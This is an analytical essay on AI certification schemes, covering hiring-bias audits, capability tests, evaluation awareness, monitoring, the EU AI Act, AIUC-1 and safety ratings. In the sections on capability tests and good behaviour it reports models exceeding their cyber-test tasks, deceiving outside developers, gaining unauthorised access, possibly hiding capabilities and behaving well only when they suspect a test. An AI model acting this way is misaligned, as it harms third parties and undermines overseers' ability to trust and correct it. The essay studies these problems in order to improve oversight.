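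Russell told Whitworth (2025) that the head of one of the largest AI companies is frightened of what AI could do but cannot slow down, because rivals would overtake the company (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*). He has also accused technology executives of playing "Russian roulette", according to Bove (2026) (*Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). The comparison is too kind in one respect, because the executives are putting other people at risk.

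This premise needs a qualification, because many near-term harms also fall on people other than the buyer. When an employer buys hiring software that discriminates, the candidates suffer. Employers still have some reason to want a fairness certificate, largely because rejected candidates can sue them. A scheme that chose its criteria by asking customers what they would pay for would therefore neglect both catastrophes and any everyday harm for which nobody can hold the customer responsible.

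An objector can accept all of this and conclude that governments should make the checks compulsory. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and argues that regulation shapes what markets reward. Fire safety and steam boilers are good precedents. nescio13 (2026), in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*, quotes the scientist Michael Nielsen, who observes that the fire code is expensive and unpopular but provides "a form of collective safety". flyingpenguin's *No Brakes, No Speed* says that steam boilers exploded hundreds of times a year when their makers certified themselves, and proposes that no AI agent should run without a renewable certificate from an independent body.

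The objection is right about who has to act, since adding a catastrophe criterion to a voluntary certificate does not make anyone want the certificate. But a compulsory system needs criteria and trained assessors, and a voluntary scheme could develop both before a law exists. Governments may also take a long time to pass one. InternetUA reports that President Trump dismissed fears of catastrophe as fake and opposed tighter regulation.

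#### Liability and insurance

Liability could create demand for certification without a law prescribing each test. If AI companies had to pay for the harm they caused, they would have a reason to buy certification that reduced it.

Legal liability works poorly for the largest harms because a company cannot lose more than it has, and after an extinction there would be no court to award damages. If a court awarded $5 million for each death, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation would cover only 300,000 deaths, even if the company kept its full value after the disaster. The company would have no further financial reason to prevent deaths beyond that number.

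Compulsory insurance would partly solve this problem, since the company would pay premiums before anything went wrong. Insurers would also be a better audience for certificates, because they lose money when an assessor misses a fault, while applicants, as Jahn and colleagues pointed out, may prefer a lenient assessor. But the premiums would be hard to set. Boiler insurers could calculate theirs from a record of hundreds of explosions a year, and one explosion did not set off the rest. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and its Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a cap on the industry's liability.

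Liability and insurance are therefore most promising for mid-range harms, such as a cyberattack that costs billions but leaves courts and insurers functioning. They would do little about extinction. They also depend on governments to make companies liable and to require the insurance, so they support the objector's conclusion more than they rebut it.

### 4. The criteria may take longer to write than the risks take to arrive

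The last premise is that certification takes time to prepare. If agreeing on criteria and training assessors takes two years, and dangerous systems arrive in one, the scheme won't be ready to assess them when they arrive.

The incident with OpenAI's agents is the strongest evidence from 2026 because it is something AI systems did rather than a forecast. Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also says progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI.

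Some safety researchers are more pessimistic. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. According to Reed, he thinks the prudent time for governments to slow the race has passed. Christiano's warning carries some extra weight because he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) points out. But these are judgements, and the agents' behaviour does not show that a takeover is a year away.

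Several writers question how near or how plausible the long-term risks are. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees "no realistic path" to AI killing everyone for at least three years, although he regards the risk as real. The post was sponsored by Mechanize, an AI company, and Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, doubts the whole idea of superintelligence and sees the harm in the eccentric way a few companies pursue it.

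Decker's forecast is a weaker objection to early work than it seems. Three years from November 2026 is not long if a certification scheme takes two years to prepare. His estimate is also about AI killing everyone, and the botnet that worries Amodei could do enormous damage long before that.

A better objection is that early criteria may be useless. Amodei himself thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Detailed tests for loss of control from that year would probably have measured the wrong things. A scheme that fixed such tests in its criteria today might repeat the mistake and lead to means-ends decoupling, where organizations meet the criteria without achieving their purpose.

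Amodei also argues that current models are far more informative than those of 2023, so the case for waiting has weakened. Schemes could build on existing company policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published policies on severe risks. The policies it studied set capability thresholds, such as a model's potential to help with biological weapons or to replicate itself, and commit companies to test whether a model is approaching them. The companies wrote these thresholds for themselves, so an independent scheme should not simply adopt them. But it could compare them now and decide who may inspect a model and when a developer must report an incident. It could work out the details of the tests later. Much of this work would still be useful even if the sceptics are right about the dates.

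### Whose lives the argument counts

Most of the case for catastrophe criteria does not depend on the concern for future generations that motivates some futurists. The million deaths in the expected-harm example and the 8 billion in the extinction example could all be of people alive today. Counting future people is necessary only when the reduction in risk is too small for the benefit to living people to justify the cost, and the estimates are also least reliable in those cases.

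The premise about missing demand holds even if only people alive today count, since the $80 billion in the example went entirely to them. Counting future people would add to the shortfall, because they cannot buy certificates, sue or vote. The timing premise depends even less on future people, since it concerns dangers that may be only a few years away.

The argument from irreversibility depends only partly on counting future people. People alive today have an interest in not losing control of AI, because they would have to live with the result. But suppose AI helped a government entrench itself permanently without killing anyone, and left most current citizens comfortable. Most of those who lost their political freedom would be people born later, so anyone who wanted to rank that outcome alongside a million deaths would need to count them.

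Someone who cares only about people now alive could accept much of the case for putting long-term risks first, if persuaded that a catastrophe was likely enough and that a certification criterion would make it less likely.

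## Which risks a certificate can vouch for

A criterion about catastrophe can reduce the risk only if an assessor can tell whether an AI system meets it, and the same is true of a criterion about discrimination. Before a scheme can honestly vouch for either, it needs:

- a defined harm, so that two assessors would look for the same thing
- a test to run or a record to inspect
- a pass mark that the scheme sets before anyone sees the result
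- a competent assessor with enough access to apply the test
- a period for which the result holds, and a list of changes that would end it early

The table applies these conditions to bias in hiring software and to loss of human control over an advanced AI model.

| Condition | Bias in hiring software | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Defined harm | Several clear definitions, which can conflict | Clear for single forbidden acts, vague for control as a whole |
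| Test or record | Records of who applied and who advanced, often with gaps | Simulated tasks, which the model may recognise as tests |
| Pass mark | A selection ratio of four-fifths, by convention | None that developers and evaluators share |
| Assessor with access | Many auditing firms, often without the vendor's data | A few specialist bodies, which rely on the developer's consent |
| Period | Until the software or the mix of applicants changes | Until the model, its tools or its permissions change |

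Hiring bias does better in most rows because employers keep records of whom they select, and discrimination law has given people long practice at measuring the results. Being a near-term harm is not the reason, since other near-term harms have neither advantage. For example, no record shows whether recruiters who rely on software are slowly losing the ability to judge candidates themselves, and nobody has agreed how much of that loss would be too much. In 2021, Cihon and colleagues thought the most mature methods were probably those for documenting a system's training data and characteristics. Methods for checking fairness, explainability, safety and security in general were still under development.

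### Two measures of fairness that conflict

Even hiring bias needs a more exact definition than it seems to. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women could do it well, perhaps because local colleges long discouraged women from training for it. Statisticians call these shares, 60% and 30%, the base rates. The vendor has two versions of its software.

| Candidates advanced | Men | Women |
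|---|---|---|
| Version A, qualified | 54 of 60 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Version A, unqualified | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Version A, total | 58 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Version B, qualified | 54 of 60 (90%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Version B, unqualified | 4 of 40 (10%) | 17 of 70 (24%) |
| Version B, total | 58 of 100 | 47 of 100 |

Version A makes mistakes at the same rate for both sexes, because qualified women have the same chance of being selected as qualified men, and unqualified women the same chance as unqualified men. But its selection ratio is 34 / 58, or 0.59, far below four-fifths. Version B passes the four-fifths test, with a ratio of 47 / 58, or 0.81, by giving unqualified women more than twice the chance of unqualified men.

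Better engineering would not remove the conflict. Even perfectly accurate software would advance 60% of the men and 30% of the women, for a ratio of 0.5. More generally, if the software advances a share *t* of qualified candidates and a share *f* of unqualified ones, whatever their sex, the men's selection rate is 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* and the women's is 0.3*t* + 0.7*f*. For the women's rate to reach four-fifths of the men's, *f* has to be at least 0.47*t*. Software could therefore pass both tests only if unqualified candidates had nearly half the chance of qualified ones, which would make it a poor way to choose staff.

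A third possible complaint about Version A is that about 93% of the men it advances are qualified, but only 79% of the women are. Employers who notice this may start to trust its decisions about women less.

People who think an employer should help to offset unequal training will consider B fairer, and people who think it should treat equally able applicants alike will consider A fairer. An auditor can calculate every figure in the table but cannot determine from them which version is fairer, so the scheme's designers have to decide which figure to base certification on.

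The measures also need different records. To calculate the selection ratio, an auditor needs each candidate's sex and result. To compare error rates, the auditor must also know which rejected candidates could have done the job, but the employer never finds out because it did not hire them.

### What happened in New York

Local Law 144, New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools, uses the selection ratio, which is the easier measure to check. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. That autumn, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and notices the law requires, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted a report.

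The numbers do not show that nearly every employer was breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers can use the same software and have different obligations if only one of them gives the score more weight than anything else. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study's title refers to the fact that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report was required to have one.

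Only nine of the 386 selection ratios in the reports that employers published were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients had reason to decline, because a low ratio is useful evidence for a rejected candidate's lawyer, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation. One employer had already taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began looking. The published reports also omitted a fifth of the ratios, because the city's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous people.

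The State Comptroller's auditors later checked how well the city was enforcing the law. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of the 17 may not be violations, but borderline cases alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large. At least part of the cause was that DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

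The private auditors also had difficulties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave each auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's model or its training data. An employer may also pool its records with those of the vendor's other customers, and the published ratio may then reveal little about its own hiring. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to automate these audits at the firm Eticas.ai. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they include the choice of metrics and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. Yearly audits are also infrequent for software that a vendor may update every few weeks.

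The city could fix most of these faults by setting a pass mark, keeping a public register of reports and requiring vendors to open their data to auditors. Enforcement may also have improved since the students did their search. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new data analysis division. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

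A voluntary certificate would avoid some of the confusion, because a product either has one or does not. Failures would still go unpublished unless the certifier named the applicants it turned down. Naming them would make the certifier's record more informative, but it would deter some vendors from applying.

### What dangerous-capability tests establish

Some long-term risks meet the conditions better than many near-term ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had been testing leading models for two years by the end of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people among the areas tested. In a typical cyber test, assessors ask the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The task is clear, success is obvious, and anyone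 with access to the model can repeat the test.

One success is strong evidence that a model can do a task, but failures are weaker evidence that it can't. If a model fails 43 times out of 43, the assessor can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 7%. At a rate of 7%, an attacker who could try 50 times would almost certainly succeed. The attacker might also achieve a higher success rate than the assessor did by using better instructions, more computing power or extra tools.

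The model might even hide capabilities during the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but it lists the possibility that the company has underestimated them as one limitation of this argument.

Capability tests also become less useful to a certifier as models improve. If a model cannot carry out a serious attack, the certifier can vouch for that inability. Once the model becomes capable of one, the certifier has to vouch either that safeguards stop people from misusing it or that it will not carry out such an attack of its own accord. The second claim is central to loss of control and is much harder to check.

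### Why good behaviour is harder to certify

In July 2026, AISI ran cyber tests on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, which Christiano cited, it tried to deceive outside software developers. AISI (2026) considered the incident serious, although it caused no real-world harm.

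Nine bad runs are more than enough to refuse a certificate for good behaviour, but granting one requires far more good runs. If the next model completed 43 runs without a fault, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be almost 7%. To be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one task in 10,000, an assessor would need about 30,000 faultless runs. A well-funded laboratory could run that many tests, but the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use.

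That assumption is now doubtful because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

Suppose a certificate rests on 1,000 tests without a fault, and in 960 of them the model mentioned that it might be in a test. If the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, its rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. If suspicion makes it behave well, those 960 tests are not evidence of how it ordinarily behaves, and the other 40 are compatible with a rate of up to 7%. The 7% figure is pessimistic, since a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. But it could also be too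 optimistic, because a model that never mentions a test may still suspect one.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested matters, and cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the results. Investigators looked inside the model for signs of test awareness, and an AI judge then scored whether those signs were connected to a concrete choice. They were connected in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. The 43% figure may be so much lower than AISI's because this standard is stricter than merely considering the possibility of a test. The measurement doesn't show, cheema objects, whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which a certifier would need to know to correct the test results.

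In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study of the July incident for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. This doesn't excuse its behaviour, because its reasons for believing this were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

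Good behaviour in a test deserves less weight if the model suspects it is being tested, because even a badly motivated model then has a reason to behave well. A certification scheme can reasonably refuse a certificate to a model that behaves badly in tests, but it should be slower to grant one to a model that behaves well.

#### The same evidence, read two ways

AISI and Anthropic published analyses of the July incident on 23 October. Brinsa (2026) compares them in *Safe, as They See It*, an article about who would control AI certification. Both organisations had recreated the situation to see how other models would behave. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 started an attack 83% of the time and newer Anthropic models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic doubted that awareness of being tested explained the improvement. AISI could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned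 or only more aware of being tested, because they talked about being evaluated much more often in its own tests.

Both organisations could sign a certificate limited to the finding that the newer models attacked in no more than 13% of the replays. They disagree about how the models would behave outside a test, which is what a buyer wants to know. The drop from 83% to 13% or less is large, and Anthropic knows its own models best, but it also has a commercial interest in the favourable reading. A certifier should not adopt that reading while the other explanation is still open. Researchers could help settle the question by suppressing the models' internal signs of suspicion, or by making the test harder to tell from real work, and seeing whether the attacks return.

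Anthropic had already revised its explanation of some other incidents that year. In July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cyber tests, and attributed this mainly to operational mistakes. It thought the models had believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. According to Brinsa, it also admitted that "our pre-release auditing did not warn us."

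Outside assessors could check such readings, but they depend on the developer for access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section* of Anthropic's August risk report. They worked solely from that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR expects better terms in future. Brinsa also cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving AISI access beforehand. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but a scheme cannot promise regular assessments if the applicant decides each time whether to allow one.

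### Certifying the process instead

Assessors can verify how a developer works even if they cannot verify how its model will behave. A scheme could require the company to test every model before release and keep the logs, to report serious incidents within a fixed time, and to give a named person the authority to stop a release. Each requirement leaves records that an assessor can inspect. Process criteria can also cover what happens after release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

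Cihon and colleagues favour criteria of this kind because people and institutions change more slowly than technology. For technical criteria, they recommend regular review by an expert body, or a clause that ends the scheme unless somebody updates them. None of the seven certification programmes they surveyed in 2021 certified the management of processes.

The disadvantage of certifying good process is that a diligent company can still release a dangerous model. Anthropic audited its models before release, disclosed the incidents and published a correction when it changed its mind. An assessor might well have accurately certified all of that, and the models would still have misbehaved. This would be means-ends decoupling, in which a company meets the criteria without achieving their purpose.

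The records can also be ambiguous. Forty incident reports in a year could come from an unsafe model or from unusually honest staff. If the person with the authority to stop releases has never used it, every release may have been safe, or that person may have been afraid to stop one.

A scheme can reduce the problem by testing whether the process works. The certifier could hide ten known faults in a model and count how many the company's auditors find. Finding nine would be much better evidence than complete paperwork, although it would only show that the auditors can catch the kinds of fault the certifier thought to plant. The certifier could also hold a drill in which the named person has to halt a release at short notice.

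Another option is to certify the barriers around a model. After the July incident, AISI worked on the security and monitoring of its test environment, on the principle that such an environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. Assessors don't need to trust the model to check whether a supposedly isolated system can reach the internet. Brinsa similarly argues that, for models in use, a certifier should approve a particular combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. An assistant that drafts emails and an agent that can send them may run on the same model, but one certificate should not cover both. The certifier would have to reassess the agent if its owner gave it new permissions or a barrier turned out to have a gap.

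Monitoring is one of the main controls, and it is getting harder. Many companies use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning and to block harmful steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties this depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A certificate for monitoring should therefore be valid for only a short time.

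### AI at or above human level

Cihon and colleagues suggest that AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in many domains "might not be a viable object of certification", because people could be unable to take the corrective actions a certification required. Certification might then be useful only during development, while people still control the system.

The reason they give is too broad, because matching people in many domains does not by itself put a system beyond human control. Current models do many kinds of skilled work at least as well as people, and their developers can still test, restrict and replace them. A certifier can also refuse approval before anyone loses control. If people would be powerless over a system after its release, that is a reason to demand more evidence beforehand, as Stuart Russell does in comparing AI with aircraft, but it does not show that the evidence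 is impossible to gather.

Evaluation awareness is a better reason for the same conclusion. The more a system understands about its situation, the less its good behaviour in tests reveals about its behaviour elsewhere. This problem has already appeared, while people are still in charge. Barriers have a similar limit. Assessors can check them only against attacks that people or other AI systems can think of, so nobody could be confident that a barrier would hold against a system that can invent better ones. Cihon and colleagues are therefore probably right about systems far more capable than people, but the problem starts earlier than they suggest and grows gradually.

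That leaves development as the thing to certify. Cihon and colleagues hope that certificates for research programmes could build trust between rival developers by informing them about each other's safety measures. If governments were building the systems, an international body could do the certifying, perhaps like the regimes that monitor chemical and nuclear materials. The nuclear comparison is only partly encouraging, because inspectors can weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, whereas someone can secretly copy an AI model without removing the original.

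Development can be dangerous too, as the incidents with OpenAI's agents and Mythos 5 showed. A development certificate would therefore have to apply before testing, and perhaps before training, and cover the barriers as well as the company's procedures. Even then, it would certify only the developer's conduct, so its wording should not suggest that the finished system is safe.

### Should schemes certify what they can measure?

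"Certify what can be measured" is a sound rule for wording a certificate. A certificate is a statement of fact, and comparing selection ratios doesn't give an assessor a basis for stating that software is fair in every sense. An assessor who has watched a model in 1,000 simulated tasks can report what it did in those tasks, and should add how often it appeared to identify a task as a possible test. An assessor who inspected only the company's procedures should state that on the certificate.

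Ranking risks by how easily they can be measured is unsound, because ease of measurement has no fixed relation to how bad a harm is. Suppose an employer loses its records of candidates' sex. Bias against women becomes impossible to measure, but the women it rejects are no better off. Likewise, if researchers found a reliable test for loss of control over AI, the test would not change the size of the danger, but it would strengthen the case for including that risk in a certificate.

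A scheme that cannot yet test for a serious risk can list it as excluded from the certificate, apply process criteria to it, and spend part of its fees on developing a test. Dropping the risk would also give applicants a reason to obstruct testing. If schemes gave priority to the risks that were easiest to measure, an AI developer could lower a risk's priority by refusing assessors the access they need to measure it. Employers in New York similarly had reason to avoid audits that might produce evidence against them.

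## One certificate or several: how schemes set their scope

A scheme that covers several risks can combine the results in one certificate, issue a separate certificate for each kind of risk, or publish grades and let buyers judge for themselves. A scheme can avoid this choice by covering only near-term or only long-term risks. Examples of most of these designs already exist.

### The seven programmes of 2021

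In 2021 Cihon and colleagues reviewed seven AI certification programmes and proposals, all of which focused on the AI of the time.

| Programme | What it would certify | Position in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission White Paper | AI systems | Proposal for compulsory outside assessment of high-risk uses |
| ECPAIS, from the engineers' association IEEE | AI systems | In development |
| Malta's AI Innovative Technology Arrangement | An AI system for one particular use | Open since summer 2020, with no applications |
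| Turing Certification, Australia | Companies and low-risk systems | Proposed in 2018, not enacted |
| Queen's University, Canada | People who take a two-day executive course | Not yet run |
| Elements of AI, Finland | People who take an introductory course | More than 500,000 sign-ups |
| Danish IT-security and data label | Companies | In development |

Only one programme had many participants, and it certified people who had finished some exercises, which doesn't help anyone choose a product. Malta's programme had a dedicated regulator and accredited auditors, and it required a log of the system's activity and a safeguard for specified failures. It still had no applicants, so careful design evidently doesn't create demand.

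Two of the seven are especially relevant to scope: the White Paper, which led to the European Union's AI Act, and ECPAIS, which became a certificate called CertifAIEd. None of the seven certified how a company manages AI development, a gap that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 has since filled.

### Near-term risks only: IEEE CertifAIEd

The IEEE created ECPAIS in October 2018 with criteria for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias, according to TechTalks' *How certification promotes responsible innovation in the algorithmic age* (2020). IEEE CertifAIEd has since added privacy and now certifies both products and professionals.

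The IEEE describes four phases of product certification on its website. The vendor and the IEEE's experts agree on what they will examine, then identify the product's ethical risks and the relevant criteria. An assessor compares the product with those criteria, and the IEEE issues a mark if the product conforms. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* (2022) breaks the goal of preventing harmful bias into "drivers" that promote the goal and "inhibitors" that work against it.

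All four criteria mainly concern near-term risks. The accountability criterion includes human oversight, which also matters for long-term risks, but there is no separate criterion for weapons, catastrophic cyberattacks or loss of control. This scope is reasonable for hiring software but would be seriously incomplete for a general-purpose model.

The IEEE lists its four criteria openly, but it advertises CertifAIEd as "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI". A buyer who sees only the mark would not know that it leaves out catastrophic risks. People who worry about those risks could fairly object to that description even if they accepted the criteria.

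Cihon and colleagues advised the IEEE to issue distinct marks for transparency, accountability and bias, which would have been more informative, but the IEEE issues a single CertifAIEd mark. Which criteria apply depends on the product's risk profile, so two products with the same mark may have been assessed against different criteria. A buyer interested in bias should therefore ask the vendor for the profile as well as the certificate.

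### Separate tracks: the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, has different rules for different kinds of AI. One set covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, policing and many medical devices. Another covers general-purpose models, with additional duties for developers of the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

Only the rules for high-risk systems involve certification. The provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, and then attach the CE mark. For some products, including many medical devices, an outside body carries out the assessment and issues a certificate. A vendor of hiring software assesses its own product, signs a declaration and attaches the mark.

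The final law allows self-certification, so it is more lenient than the White Paper, which had called for outside assessment of high-risk uses in general. Cihon and colleagues rated self-certification as very feasible but poor at matching certificates to the facts, although strong penalties after a harm occurs can reduce this problem.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but it does not receive a certificate or a CE mark for doing so. A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply. *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the relevant part of the code, covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and incident reporting. For example, the main risk categories in one developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) are cyberattacks,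 loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

#### What the EU has postponed

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 (ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply a year later, but the EU amended the AI Act just before the deadline. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the changes, which came into force on 27 July 2026. Standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI embedded in other products has until 2 August 2028 (Mondaq's *AI round up August 2026*, 2026).

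The EU has delayed the part of the AI Act that covers hiring discrimination, while the part that covers loss of control is already in force. According to the Software Improvement Group, civil-society groups have warned that the delay weakens safeguards for the people the Act is meant to protect. Industry groups have complained about the pace and complexity of compliance.

The delay is better explained by late technical standards, which companies needed to show that they complied, than by long-term risks distracting lawmakers from near-term harms. A European standard for managing the quality of high-risk systems, EN 18286, now exists. BSI, the British standards body, says that following it gives a presumption of conformity with the Act. From 2 December 2026, the same amendments also address near-term harms without needing a certification system, by banning AI that generates child sexual abuse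 material or non-consensual intimate images.

The amendments may also make bias easier to measure. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they let more companies process sensitive personal data to detect bias, provided that this is strictly necessary and the companies protect and promptly delete the data. This could help auditors who lack records of candidates' race or disability, though the amendments do not oblige any company to look for bias.

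Separate tracks let each set of rules fit what it covers, so a hiring vendor does not have to test for an AI takeover and a model developer does not have to check every employer's use of its model. But one track can fall behind the other, and a buyer who relies on one certificate learns about only some of the risks. Once the high-risk rules apply, for example, the CE mark on a hiring tool will be evidence about the tool, but not about whether the model inside it could help someone build a weapon.

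The tracks also do not divide risks neatly into near-term and long-term. The developer's framework includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights in systemic risk, so discrimination by a widely used model could count. The law divides AI by type of system, which a company can determine in advance more easily than whether a risk is "near-term".

### One certificate for both clusters: AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as sending emails or paying refunds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the international Financial Stability Board, reproduces the standard's 15 July 2026 version, which contains 51 active requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

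Two of the 51 requirements concern large-scale misuse. F001 covers cyberattacks, and F002 covers "catastrophic" misuse, meaning misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the vendor must "implement or document guardrails". The main evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model. The vendor "may" monitor the agent's conversations for signs of weapons development but is not required to.

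The requirements for everyday failures are much stricter. Outside experts must test at least every three months for harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's intended scope, invented information and unauthorised actions. No outside expert has to test whether the agent would help someone make a weapon. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements, and advises buyers to ask what testing took place.

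This difference has a practical reason. A small company that builds a customer-service agent on someone else's model cannot run its own study of biological weapons, and the model's developer has far more expertise. But AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that testing the underlying model cannot show whether a particular deployment has appropriate controls. This also applies to catastrophic misuse, since a vendor might give the agent new tools or weaken a safeguard after the developer finishes its tests.

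No requirement in AIUC-1 mentions loss of control, but several are relevant to it, including limits on what data an agent can access and quarterly tests for unauthorised actions. These could catch an agent that oversteps its permissions on an ordinary task. They are much weaker evidence about a highly capable system that tries to avoid correction. Mechanisms that let users pause or stop the agent are optional.

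Coverage of near-term harms is also uneven. The standard lists bias as a harmful output alongside angry replies and offensive content, and one of its examples is a filter for biased statements. But a hiring agent could be polite to every candidate and still select men far more often than women, and the quarterly tests might miss this unless the vendor had included unequal selection in its own list of risks. AIUC-1 therefore addresses both near-term and long-term risks, but a civil-rights group or a biosecurity researcher would have little reason to think it covers their subject thoroughly.

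#### An insurer that also certifies

Outside auditors accredited by AIUC examine the vendor's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC also wrote the standard and, as Zeltser points out, sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. The vendor chooses the auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

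AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money, because they would have to pay for losses caused by the agents they insure. This argument is strong for mistaken refunds and leaked customer data, which happen often enough for an insurer to notice its own errors, but weak for a biological attack, which may never happen while the policy is in force and could cost more than the insurer owns. The incentive is therefore weakest for F002, where AIUC-1 also requires the least independent testing.

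### Separate grades: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, grades AI companies twice a year. Its July 2026 *AI Safety Index* covered nine companies. Seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell, graded them on 37 indicators in six areas, with nine indicators for current harms and four for existential safety. The table shows the grades for these two areas and the overall grade, which also reflects the other four areas.

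| Company | Current harms | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C |
| Meta | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The overall grade can mislead someone who cares about only one of these areas. Meta has a better overall grade than Z.ai, but Z.ai did better on current harms and both failed on existential safety. Readers with access to the separate grades can see this and decide for themselves how much each area matters.

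The Index is a rating with no pass mark, not a certificate. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* stresses that its scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. An employer could use the scores to compare suppliers but could not infer from Anthropic's B- that a hiring tool built on Claude is fair.

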